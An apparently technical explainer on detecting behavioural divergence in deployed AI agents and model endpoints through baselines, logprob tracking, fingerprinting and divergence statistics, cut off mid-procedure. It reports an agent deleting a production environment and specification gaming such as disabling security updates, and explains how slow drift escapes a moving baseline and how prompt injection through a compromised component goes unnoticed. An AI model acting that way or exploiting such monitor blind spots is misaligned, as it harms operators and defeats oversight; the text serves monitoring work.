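# Detecting early behavioural divergence in AI systems with baselines and explained deviations

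## Behavioural divergence and three ways to detect trouble

Behavioural divergence is a lasting change in how an AI system acts compared with an earlier reference period. Operators look for it because a system's behaviour can change before anything visibly fails and without matching any known attack. The detection methods come mostly from computer security and statistics. Engineers now apply them to language models that providers serve over a network and to agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them look things up and take actions.

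Suppose a company uses an agent to answer support tickets. When a customer reports a missing parcel, the agent looks up the customer's record, checks the order, writes a reply and closes the ticket. Throughout the spring, the agent reads about three customer records per ticket, but in June it reads about six. It still closes tickets as fast, customers rate its replies as highly, and it makes every extra read with a tool it has permission to use. The agent's behaviour has changed, but it isn't obvious whether the change is a problem.

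### Signature, failure, baseline

Many security teams would start by searching for a signature, a stored pattern of a known attack or known bad behaviour. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2007, gives the example of an e-mail with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named "freepics.exe", which together identify a known piece of malware. An attacker who renames the file "freepics2.exe" gets past a detector that looks for the old name. For the support agent, a signature might be a phrase from earlier attempts to hijack such agents, or a command that exports the whole customer table. A simple signature detector would miss the six lookups because it examines one event at a time, and each lookup is ordinary on its own.

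The company could also wait for something to fail. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from December 2025 in which an Amazon Web Services coding agent, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. An outage like that is obvious without a detector, but the support agent hasn't caused one. If the extra records are leaking, the company will find out from a customer's complaint or a regulator's letter, perhaps months later.

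The remaining method is to compare the agent's behaviour with a baseline, a record of how it normally behaves. This picks up the doubling in June without a theory of what kind of trouble it might be. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of security monitoring, describes behaviour-based detection as the only way to see an attack that uses legitimate tools and valid credentials. That is a little too strong, since a failure may eventually expose such an attack and a tight permission (one ticket, one record) might block it outright. But the claim seems about right where permissions are loose and the attack is still under way. The drawback is that harmless changes also set off the alarm.

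### The basic terms

A trace is the ordered record of each tool an agent called, the arguments it passed and what came back. For the lost parcel, the trace might show the agent searching for the customer's e-mail address, reading the matching record, reading the order, sending a reply and closing the ticket. A feature is a measurable property of behaviour that an operator computes from traces. Here the feature is the number of customer records read per ticket. Other possible features are the length of replies and the share of requests that the agent refuses.

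The baseline is a record of normal behaviour, such as the April and May values of that feature, that the operator compares with new behaviour. It has to include the normal spread, not just a single average, because AI outputs can vary even when the input does not, as NIST (2026) stresses in a report on monitoring deployed AI systems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes finding that spread through repeated runs and setting the threshold where normal variation or adaptation becomes unwarranted drift.

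A deviation is the measured difference between new behaviour and the baseline. If the support agent's daily average in spring was 3.0 records per ticket, with a standard deviation of 0.3 from day to day, then a day at 6.0 lies

$$z = \frac{6.0 - 3.0}{0.3} = 10$$

standard deviations above normal. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a number like that.

A deviation may be harmless or brief. The 2007 guide mentions a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job did not run while the detector was learning what is normal, its next run is likely to trigger an alert. The support agent would also deviate briefly on the day a courier swaps a van-load of parcels, because every complaint would involve two customers and the agent would have to look up both. Behavioural divergence means a change that lasts. If the agent is still reading six records per ticket at the end of June,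 after the parcels have been sorted out, its behaviour has diverged. The detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, between the change and the alert it causes. If the change happens on 1 June and the alert comes on 5 June, the delay is four days, or 2,000 tickets at 500 a day.

The example so far covers one change in one agent, but judging a detector requires many cases, some bad and some normal. Suppose a vendor runs the support agent for 1,000 client companies, and a thorough investigation later establishes that 20 of those agents were reading records in June that they had no legitimate reason to read. The base rate, the share of all cases that are bad, is 2%. The detector flagged 15 of the 20 bad agents, so its recall, the share of bad cases that it flags, is 75%. It also flagged 49 of the 980 normal agents, a false positive rate of 5%. The vendor's staff therefore had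 64 alerts to investigate, of which 15 pointed to a bad agent. The precision, the share of alerts that point to a bad agent, is about 23%.

Precision falls as failures become rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on test runs of which 87% had failed, but warns that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

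What counts as a false positive depends on whether testers are looking for divergence or harm. If a client's agent reads more records because a developer reorganised the database, a detector that flags the change would score a hit in a test for divergence but a false positive in a test for harm. A published false positive rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which one was tested.

### Where a deviation comes from

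The doubling could have at least five different sources, and most of them are dull.

The provider may have changed the model. Many companies rent a model through an endpoint, the address to which they send requests, and the provider can replace the model at that address. A newer version might read each record a second time before replying. Participants in the workshops behind the NIST report named "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" as a difficulty of monitoring.

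The company may also have changed the harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions and runs its actions. For example, a manager might add a line asking the agent to check for duplicate accounts, or a developer might split each customer record into two shorter ones, so that the agent needs two reads instead of one. In the developer's case, the number of reads rises even though the model works the same way as before.

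The inputs may have changed instead. For example, the company may have started selling family plans, so a typical ticket now concerns two people. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), which surveys work on validating agents, found the same channels of change repeatedly in the literature: an agent's memory and the context it retrieves, the versions and formats of its tools, and its environment or workload. All of these can change without an attacker.

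An attacker does sometimes steer the agent, though, either by prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a ticket, or through one of the agent's components. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario very close to the running case. An organisation has an agent that sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. It adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. A malicious actor compromises the component, and the agent, which relies on stored authorisation decisions when it should check each request afresh, can now invoke sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

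The last source is the agent's own pursuit of something its operator did not want. The most common form is usually called specification gaming, where a system meets the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. A support agent tuned for high customer ratings might look up what refunds other customers received and match the most generous one, which would keep its ratings high. Experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed rated over-thoroughness, meaning that a system does far more than its task requires, among the most actionable signs of a system slipping out of control. An agent that made twice as many reads for the same tickets would show this sign, but so would a new model version that is merely careful.

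So the deviation alone does not identify its source. Bayes' rule makes the reason exact. For a deviation $D$ and two candidate causes $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If a database change and a hijacked component would be equally likely to double the reads, the first fraction on the right equals 1, and the doubling leaves the odds between them unchanged. The operator then has only a prior opinion to rely on. Since developers change tools every week and attacks are rare, the operator will favour the harmless explanation, which helps an attacker.

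Telling the possible causes apart takes evidence from other features or from records outside the agent. If reads doubled on the day of a database release in every agent that uses the database, the release is probably the cause. The release is a less likely explanation if reads doubled in only one agent and the extra records belong to customers whom no ticket mentions.

Such evidence can be hard to get. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the architecture of agent systems can obscure what caused an action, because a chain of planning, retrieval and execution agents may share the decision and their logs are scattered. It also describes an attacker whose actions through a trusted procurement agent leave legitimate-looking audit logs, delaying detection. Causes can also combine, as in the ticket scenario, where the attacker could get in only because the organisation had already changed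 the agent's components.

### From user accounts to agents

The idea of watching for departures from normal behaviour goes back to a general model of intrusion detection that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published in 1987. A system built on this model keeps a historical profile of each user, matches each new audit log entry against the right profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports anomalies. The model can be applied to AI because it does not depend on the type of computer, the weakness an intruder exploits or the kind of intrusion.

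By November 2001, when NIST's *Intrusion Detection Systems* appeared, the field had settled on two approaches, misuse detection and anomaly detection. Misuse detection looks for patterns of events that describe known attacks. Anomaly detection builds profiles of normal behaviour and looks for departures from them, assuming that attacks differ from legitimate activity. Most commercial products then relied on misuse detection, while anomaly detection was still mainly a research subject.

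Anomaly detection and misuse detection were never clearly separate. In one example from the same document, an anomaly detector works out how many files a user normally opens, and a misuse detector then uses that number in a rule that raises an alarm if the user exceeds it by ten percent. The same rule applied to customer records would have caught the support agent. When NIST replaced the document in 2007, it dropped the term "misuse detection", reasoning that signatures are not the only way to detect misuse.

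Security vendors later built products on the anomaly side of the split, called user behaviour analytics. In 2015 the research firm Gartner widened the name to user and entity behaviour analytics, to cover devices, applications and servers as well as people. The approach extends easily from servers to AI agents. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes a system that keeps a separate baseline for each identity, human or not. For non-human identities, the system watches for events such as a connection to a new outside destination or a new reader of a dataset, and for abnormal volumes of calls and reads.

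Standards for normal human behaviour don't carry over to agents, however. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, Findlay Whitelaw of the security vendor Exabeam notes that an employee who is active at 3 am may deserve a look, while an agent may legitimately work around the clock and contact dozens of services within seconds. The useful comparison is with that agent's own past behaviour. Whitelaw adds that monitoring should also consider the sequence of actions, since individually legitimate steps can add up to harm. A security vendor has an interest in saying so, but the support agent example supports the point, because each read is acceptable on its own and the total is hard to explain.

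A more important difference is that an AI agent can keep its name, credentials and job while the provider replaces the model that makes its decisions. When an account in Denning's setting began to behave strangely, a natural suspicion was that someone else was using it or that its owner was misusing it. Intrusion-detection research helps a lot with noticing a change, but less with cases where a supplier can suddenly replace the user.

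### Record, compare, decide, explain, act

In 2001, NIST described intrusion detection as a process with three parts: information sources, analysis and response. For AI systems, it helps to divide the analysis further, so that the whole process becomes a sequence of five steps.

1. Record. The operator stores traces from a period that there is reason to think normal, and computes features from them. Conventional drift monitoring watches a system's input data; *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* argues for watching the system's own behaviour, as the more direct way to see that behaviour change. No later step can recover a feature that nobody recorded.
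2. Compare. A measure of distance turns "more reads than in spring" into a number.
3. Decide. Some rule determines when the number is large enough, for long enough, to justify an alert. A hasty rule produces false alarms, and a patient one lengthens the detection delay.
4. Explain. Feature attribution divides the deviation score among the features that produced it. For the support agent nearly all of the score would fall on records read and almost none on the length of replies. That tells an investigator where to look, though it does not yet name the cause.
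5. Act. Someone investigates, restricts the agent's permissions, restores an earlier version, or concludes that the family plans explain everything and updates the baseline.

Practice is underdeveloped both in setting baselines and in responding to anomalies. Drawing on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, NIST lists setting performance baselines and thresholds among the gaps in monitoring deployed AI, and detecting drift among the barriers. One workshop participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

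## What is recorded and how a baseline is built

So far the support agent's baseline has been a single number, how many customer records it reads per ticket. The other data an operator can record depends on how much of the system it can see. A company that only rents a model sees the model's answers, sometimes with probabilities. If it also runs the harness, it sees every tool call, with its cost and timing. Only someone who runs the model itself can record activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input.

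### From behaviour to numbers

An operator can send the same prompts at regular intervals and keep the answers. Because the prompts stay the same, a change in what customers ask cannot explain a change in the answers. A scoring rule turns each answer into a number, such as its length in words, or 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried this with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, comparing the share of correct answers to each question between two versions of a model.

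They estimate that running the test hourly on one endpoint would cost $332 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. They also mention a public project that tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Fixed prompts also have the more basic limit of detecting changes only in the topics they cover. For example, algebra questions will not reveal that a model has started refusing medical questions. A provider that recognises the test questions could also give them special treatment.

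Token probabilities are cheaper and more sensitive. A language model writes by computing a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, then picking one. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities, known as logprobs. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in April and 0.6 in June may write "yes" both times, but the logprob falls from −0.11 to −0.51. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in return, and store the 5 to 20 logprobs that come with it. They repeat the request to build a table with one row per request and one column per token, then use the average of each column as the baseline. When a token is missing from a reply, they fill the gap with the lowest logprob in that reply, since the true value cannot be higher.

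The main obstacle is access to logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues reached 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, but only 164 (23%) returned logprobs. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. Because it uses only the first token, it could miss a provider that shortens replies at busy times.

Traces take more work, because they vary in length and each harness writes them in its own format. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, convert coding agents' traces into features in two stages. They first assign each event a common role, such as inspecting a file, changing it or running a test. The tool's name doesn't determine the role, since one shell command may read a file while another runs a test. They then compute 272 features, of which 144 describe decisions within a particular task, such as whether the agent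 ran a check after its last edit, and 128 are averages and standard deviations across tasks. The order of events matters because two agents may each run one test, one before its final edit and the other after, and only the second has checked that edit.

A trace shows what an agent did but not why, and it is only as detailed as the harness's logging. If an agent writes a script that reads a thousand customer records, the trace may show only one tool call. If the operator adds a tool after the baseline period, the baseline has no normal frequency for it.

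Resource use and timing are easy to record because most systems already log them. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026), which analyses 347 traces from a deployed agent, stores the number of tokens used in each tool call alongside the sequence of steps. Timestamps provide features such as the average pause between actions, how irregular the pauses are, and whether the agent slows down in the second half of a session. But a busy server or a distant data centre can cause the same slowdown as a new model. AWS's guidance page for its cloud customers, *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, calls latency and error rates "necessary but not sufficient". It recommends also recording how often an agent uses each tool, how many reasoning steps it takes and how often it hands a case to a human, on the view that subtle drift appears in these measures first.

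### Scoring text against reference texts

Text can also become a number by comparison with other text. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a monitor for coding agents that compares each user prompt with two sets of short reference texts. Positive references describe good practice, such as checking a deployment by loading the live web address. Negative references describe known mistakes, such as writing a secret key into a file. An embedding model turns every text into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar the texts are. For a prompt $q$, Compass computes

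$$\text{drift}(q) = s^{+}(q) - s^{-}(q),$$

where $s^{+}$ is the weighted average similarity to the three closest positive references and $s^{-}$ is the same for the negative ones. A score below −0.032 triggers a warning, which Compass adds to the text the agent reads.

Rewording the references helped more than any other change Wang made. The first references were maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", which separated good prompts from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Rewriting them as concrete first-person sentences, closer in form to real prompts, raised the AUROC to 0.79. A better embedding model raised it to 0.84, and adding ten more negative references raised it to 0.92.

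The last figure is too optimistic, because Wang derived those ten references from test prompts that the monitor had got wrong. The abstract reports 0.83 on separate prompts from real sessions, but the body of the paper describes those results as still to come. The maxims were also an unusually poor starting point, because a generic list of keywords for bad behaviour reached 0.75, although with the better embedding model. Even so, the rewriting added 0.29 and the new embedding model only 0.04, so the finding about references seems sound for this small test of 100 prompts.

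Compass, however, scores what the user asks rather than what the agent does, so it does not measure behavioural divergence. If the provider replaced the model, the same prompt would get the same score. To detect the replacement, an operator would have to score the agent's answers instead, presumably against references written to look like answers.

### Why identical requests get different answers

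Some of the normal spread in a baseline remains even when the request is always the same. Part of it is deliberate. A model assigns each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the serving software picks token $i$ with probability

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice is. As it approaches 0, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score, and at 0 the software takes that token. The same request should then always produce the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

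Rounding can make the answers to identical requests differ. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1004 rounds to 1000, and so does the next sum, so the answer is 1000. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1008, which rounds to 1010. Language models perform enormous numbers of such additions, and their order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason that endpoints vary. A server groups requests from different users into batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the fastest way to do the arithmetic depends on the batch size. Other users' requests can therefore change the rounding in one's own. If two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer depends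 on that choice.

An AI company asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A monitor that compared answers word for word would have reported many changes, even though the model was the same throughout.

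The effect is erratic. In a test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt's answer changed from the 58th token onwards in a batch of eight but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128. Sending requests one at a time does not remove the problem. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) traces further differences to caching, in which a server reuses earlier work on the start of a prompt, which changes how it divides up the remaining arithmetic. It also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

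Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the arithmetic so that its order does not depend on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, its improved version took 42 seconds instead of the normal 26. Only whoever runs the server can make this change. Customers of an endpoint have to measure the variation instead, by sending the same request many times and recording how much the results differ.

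When they send the requests matters as well as how many they send, because load and hardware change over time. The logprobs that Chauvin and colleagues collected from GPT-4.1 over two weeks fluctuated around a steady average. For a feature measured in $n$ runs on each of $m$ days, the variance of the overall average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{day}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{mn},$$

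where $\sigma_{\text{day}}$ is the spread between days and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ the spread between runs on the same day. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request 10% of the time, and the true rate varies by 2 percentage points from day to day. An operator who sends 900 requests in one day gets an average with a standard error of about 2.2 points. Sending 100 a day for nine days costs the same and cuts the error to 1.2.

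### A baseline belongs to a model and its harness

Studies of fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its behaviour, suggest that a baseline will not remain valid after an operator changes the harness, even if the model stays the same.

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, gave 14 models research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon, all through the same browser harness. A script in each page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and their timing. A classifier learned to identify the model from 41 features of these recordings. The researchers measured its success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100% when both are perfect. The average over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the tasks, which is about ten times better than guessing. The paper's figure of "up to 96%" is the score for the most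 recognisable model on one set of tasks.

They then ran six of the models through a second harness, which gave them the text of each page as well as a screenshot. Random guessing among the six would score about 0.17.

| Harness in the training data | F1 on Midscene.js | F1 on Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | 0.81–0.83 | 0.10–0.16 |
| Browser Use | 0.10–0.21 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Both | 0.75–0.81 | 0.74–0.78 |

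A classifier that worked well on one harness was close to useless on the other. Changing the instructions also had a large effect. In a separate test with four models, adding a prescribed browsing procedure to the prompt cut the F1 score from 0.92 to 0.44, and retraining on the new traces raised it to 0.96. Changing the software that serves the model mattered much less. In a test with three models, classifiers moved between two serving programs still scored 0.83 to 0.84.

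Wang and colleagues' study of coding agents assumed that behaviour depends on the harness. It used three pairs of small programming tasks. In one pair, the first test run works normally in one task and fails with a temporary error in the other, to show whether the agent retries at once or looks for the cause. Each sample consists of six runs, one per task. The researchers recorded 15 reference samples for each of 24 models in each of three harnesses, and fitted a separate classifier for each harness. The classifiers identified the right model for 91% to 99% of new samples. The researchers did not test whether references from one harness would work in an unknown one.

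Harnesses also leave their own traces, such as the time limits they set on commands. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) told four harnesses apart with 92% accuracy.

The model also affects behaviour. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) drew on 345,667 agent traces from 21 benchmarks and found stable differences between models after controlling for task and harness. Controlling for the harness is essential because a baseline from one harness mixes the model's habits with the harness's effects, so an operator cannot separate out the model's habits and apply them to another harness. The practical rule is to record a baseline for each combination of model and harness, and to treat a substantial rewrite of the instructions as a new harness.

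These features would also serve a monitor less well than their accuracy at naming models suggests. A monitor has to notice behaviour that matches nothing on record, which is harder than choosing from a list. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model out of the training data and tested whether the classifier could recognise it as unknown. Most models gave an AUROC above 0.60, but the most recognisable model scored below 0.5 on three of the four task sets. Wang and colleagues' detector did better, wrongly accepting 12% to 15% of samples from unfamiliar models, but it accepted and correctly named only 71% to 76% of samples from familiar ones.

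### What to compare with

The simplest baseline is a fixed reference period, such as April and May for the support agent. Because the period stays the same, small changes in behaviour add up until they are detectable. But legitimate changes add up too, and AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous".

A moving baseline updates itself from recent behaviour. AWS suggests a window of a week for agents that developers are still changing, and a month or longer for stable ones. The live monitor that Chauvin and colleagues ran on 189 endpoints used a much shorter window. It sent one request an hour and compared the latest 24 results with the 24 before them, so it was comparing each day with the previous one. It reported a change when the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average.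 Such a monitor is good at detecting the sudden replacement of a model but bad at detecting gradual change, which rarely makes much difference from one day to the next.

A peer-group baseline compares each system with similar ones at the same moment. The vendor with 1,000 clients could compare each client's agent with the median of the others, which a few misbehaving agents would hardly affect. If the provider updates the model, all the agents shift together, so the vendor avoids a thousand alerts about one event. But the comparison would also miss a harmful update that shifted them all. The peers need to do broadly similar work and, for the reasons above, use the same harness.

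Keeping a separate baseline for each task helps distinguish changes in the agent's behaviour from changes in its mix of work. Suppose the support agent reads 2 records for a lost parcel and 6 for a billing dispute, and a quarter of its tickets are disputes. It then reads an average of 3.0 records per ticket. If a price rise doubles the share of disputes to half, the average becomes 4.0, which is 3.3 standard deviations above normal, even though the agent handles each type of ticket as before. A change in the mix can also hide a problem. If disputes stop while the agent starts reading 3 records for each lost parcel instead of 2, the average stays at 3.0.

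Separate baselines catch both cases, and the browser-agent study supports using them. Its classifiers averaged 75% to 79% when trained and tested on the same kind of Wikipedia question, but only 41% to 50% when trained on one kind and tested on the other. Training on both kinds brought the score back to 77% to 81%, so a pooled baseline can work if it already contains every task. Separate baselines each have less data, and rare tasks may never have enough.

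### Warm-up, sample size and versions

A new baseline needs a warm-up period in which the detector records without raising alarms. AWS recommends two to four weeks of data per agent. Two weeks cover each day of the week twice, but even four can miss a monthly job. The detector will treat any fault already present during the warm-up as normal.

A short warm-up also gives a poor estimate of the spread. If daily values are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the standard deviation estimated from $n$ days has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(n-1)}$, or 20% for 14 days and 14% for 28. The false alarm rate is sensitive to this error because alarms depend on rare values. If the estimate is 20% too low, an alarm set at 3 estimated standard deviations triggers at 2.4 true ones, and false alarms become about six times as frequent.

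For agents, each sample should be a complete run or set of runs, not a single tool call, because the calls within a run depend on one another. In the coding-agent study, accuracy averaged over two harnesses was 94.0% with nine reference samples per model and 95.1% with fifteen, so the last 36 runs per model added only about one percentage point. A comparison also needs enough new behaviour to be reliable. In the browser-agent study, the average F1 score was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, against 0.75 for complete sessions.

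The baseline should also carry a version label that names the model, instructions, tool definitions and settings behind it. *Your Agent Has a Genome* kept the prompt, tool definitions and skill templates unchanged during its eight days of data collection, so that none of these could explain a change in behaviour. In ordinary use, the operator will want to make such changes. Before a planned update, it can run the old and new versions side by side on the same test tasks, record the difference, and start a new baseline from the new version. It should keep the old baseline in case it has to restore the old version.

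Providers' updates are harder to label. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI returns a "system_fingerprint" field to help customers track changes on its side. Other providers disclose less. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly.

A moving baseline should also stop updating while an alert is open. Otherwise it soon includes the behaviour under investigation. The support agent's jump in June put it 10 standard deviations above normal. Once five of the days in a seven-day moving average came from after the jump, the gap would shrink to 2.9 and an alarm set at 3 would turn off, even though the agent was still reading twice as many records. Freezing the baseline keeps the gap at 10 until someone decides whether the change is acceptable.

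### Slow change in a moving baseline

Freezing only helps once an alert has fired, and a slow enough change may never cause one. Suppose the support agent's reads rise by 0.03 records a day, or 0.1 standard deviations. After 100 days it reads 6 records per ticket, the same doubling as before. The operator uses an exponentially weighted mean, a common form of moving baseline that shifts each day by a fixed fraction of the distance to the newest value. With a weight of 0.05,

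$$B_t = 0.95\,B_{t-1} + 0.05\,x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the value on day $t$ and $B_t$ is the baseline after that day. Let $g_t = x_t - B_{t-1}$ be the gap between the day's value and the baseline it meets. Each day the behaviour moves up by 0.1 and the baseline closes 5% of the gap, so

$$g_{t+1} = 0.95\,g_t + 0.1.$$

If behaviour drifts by 0.1 standard deviations a day and the baseline closes 5% of the gap each day, the gap levels off at 2 standard deviations. Starting from zero, it reaches 1.0 after two weeks and 1.99 after 100 days. An alarm set at 3 never fires, although behaviour has moved 10 standard deviations by day 100. In general, with a baseline weight of $\lambda$, an alarm set at $h$ standard deviations misses any steady drift slower than $\lambda h$ standard deviations a day, which is 0.15 here.

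This calculation leaves out daily noise. With ordinary noise of one standard deviation, about one day in six would cross the line once the gap had settled, but those days would look like isolated outliers. If the operator requires three such days in a row to avoid false alarms, the wait averages roughly 300 days.

Shorter windows make drift harder to detect. With the same drift, the gap settles at only 0.4 for a plain average of the previous seven days and at 1.55 for a 30-day average. This is hard to reconcile with the AWS guidance, which promises early sight of "a slowly rising escalation rate" but also recommends weekly or monthly rolling baselines, which adapt to all change, whether or not it is legitimate.

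*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports a related blind spot in reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. Each agent had a monitor that compared events with the predictions of the agent's internal model of its surroundings. Detection had a sharp threshold, whose position depended on the noise, the detector and the environment. In fragile environments, the agent could collapse before its monitor detected anything.

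Keeping a fixed baseline alongside the moving one would solve the problem with the support agent. The agent would pass 3 standard deviations from the fixed baseline on about day 30, when it was reading 3.9 records per ticket. The moving baseline would still catch sudden jumps after a long period of legitimate change. If only the fixed baseline raises an alarm, the operator also learns that the change was probably gradual.

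The fixed baseline will eventually need replacing, but not on a routine schedule. An operator who re-recorded it every four weeks would reset it after a drift of 2.8 standard deviations, just before the alarm went off. Before the baseline is replaced, someone should compare the proposed one with the original and be able to explain the difference.

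## Measuring how far a model's answers have moved

Suppose the company behind the support agent rents its model through an endpoint. It sent a fixed set of prompts in April and saved the answers, and it sends the same prompts again in June. The wording of the answers will differ, but it also differed between runs in April. The company therefore wants to know whether the old and new answers could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same probabilities for every possible answer to each prompt.

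A model's name doesn't reliably identify the system behind it, so a comparison of answers over time can't rely on the name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 readings of OpenAI's "system_fingerprint" field over two months. None of the six model names they followed was stable enough to identify a fixed system, even when the name included a date. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that none of nine model providers published enough for an outsider to check that the model on offer is the one its safety documents describe.

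The best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. The drop in accuracy is easy to misread because the June score depended on the mix of test numbers. Half were prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite, so it scored about 50%. On a test of only composite numbers, it would have scored close to 100%.

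Accuracy also requires questions with known right answers. Most newer methods compare the answers with one another instead, so they work on any prompt.

### Answers sorted into categories

In the simplest case, every answer falls into one of a few categories. Suppose the company grades answers to borderline requests as full, partial or refused. In April the shares were 60%, 30% and 10%, and in June they were 80%, 10% and 10%. A monitor that tracked only refusals would miss the shift from partial to full answers.

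The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each set of shares with the average of the two, which here is 70%, 20% and 10%. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the old and new shares of category $i$, and $m_i$ is their average, then

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

For April the sum is $0.6\log_2(0.6/0.7) + 0.3\log_2(0.3/0.2) + 0 = 0.042$. For June it is $0.8\log_2(0.8/0.7) + 0.1\log_2(0.1/0.2) + 0 = 0.054$. The divergence is the average of the two sums, 0.048 bits.

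The scale runs from 0, when the two periods have identical shares, to 1 bit, when they have no category in common. A divergence of 0.048 bits means that if a colleague tosses a coin to choose April or June and shows you one answer from that month, the answer gives you on average 0.048 of the 1 bit you need to name the month. One answer is therefore very little evidence of which month was chosen, but a few hundred answers from that month are useful evidence. The divergence is a sum over categories, so an operator can see which category contributed most.

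The divergence can predict practical consequences well. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) measured it between texts rewritten by 23 model versions, and trained a detector of AI writing on each version. The further apart two versions were, the worse a detector trained on one was at recognising text from the other (rank correlation −0.85 over 253 pairs).

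Free text is harder to compare, because two long answers are almost never identical. If each whole answer counts as its own category, the April and June samples share no categories, and the divergence is 1 bit even if the model hasn't changed.

### Distances between free texts

One solution is to measure how far apart the answers are instead of whether they match, using the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces. The energy distance compares the typical gap between an old and a new answer with the typical gaps within each sample:

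$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert.$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two random old answers, $Y$ and $Y'$ are two random new ones, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. (Some textbooks take the square root.)

For example, if each answer is described only by its length, two old answers might have 10 and 12 words and two new ones 13 and 15. The four gaps between old and new answers are 3, 5, 1 and 3 words, which average 3. The gap between the two answers within each sample is 2. The energy distance is therefore $2 \times 3 - 2 - 2 = 2$.

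The true energy distance between two distributions is zero only if they are the same. It therefore responds to a change in spread even when the average stays the same, for example when a model starts giving both very short and very long answers. An estimate from a small sample can be negative by chance.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a closely related measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, which replaces distances with similarities and reverses the signs. Their similarity score counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. They tested it on models with known alterations, such as a watermark or quantisation, which means storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median recall of 77.4% at a false positive rate of 5%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from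 32-bit versions of a model, though few users would care about that difference.

### The permutation test

A distance means little unless the operator knows how large it would be if nothing had changed. A permutation test estimates this by shuffling the data.

1. Compute the distance between the old and the new answers.
2. Put all the answers in one pile and remove the labels "old" and "new".
3. Shuffle the pile and deal it into two groups of the original sizes.
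4. Compute the distance between these two groups.
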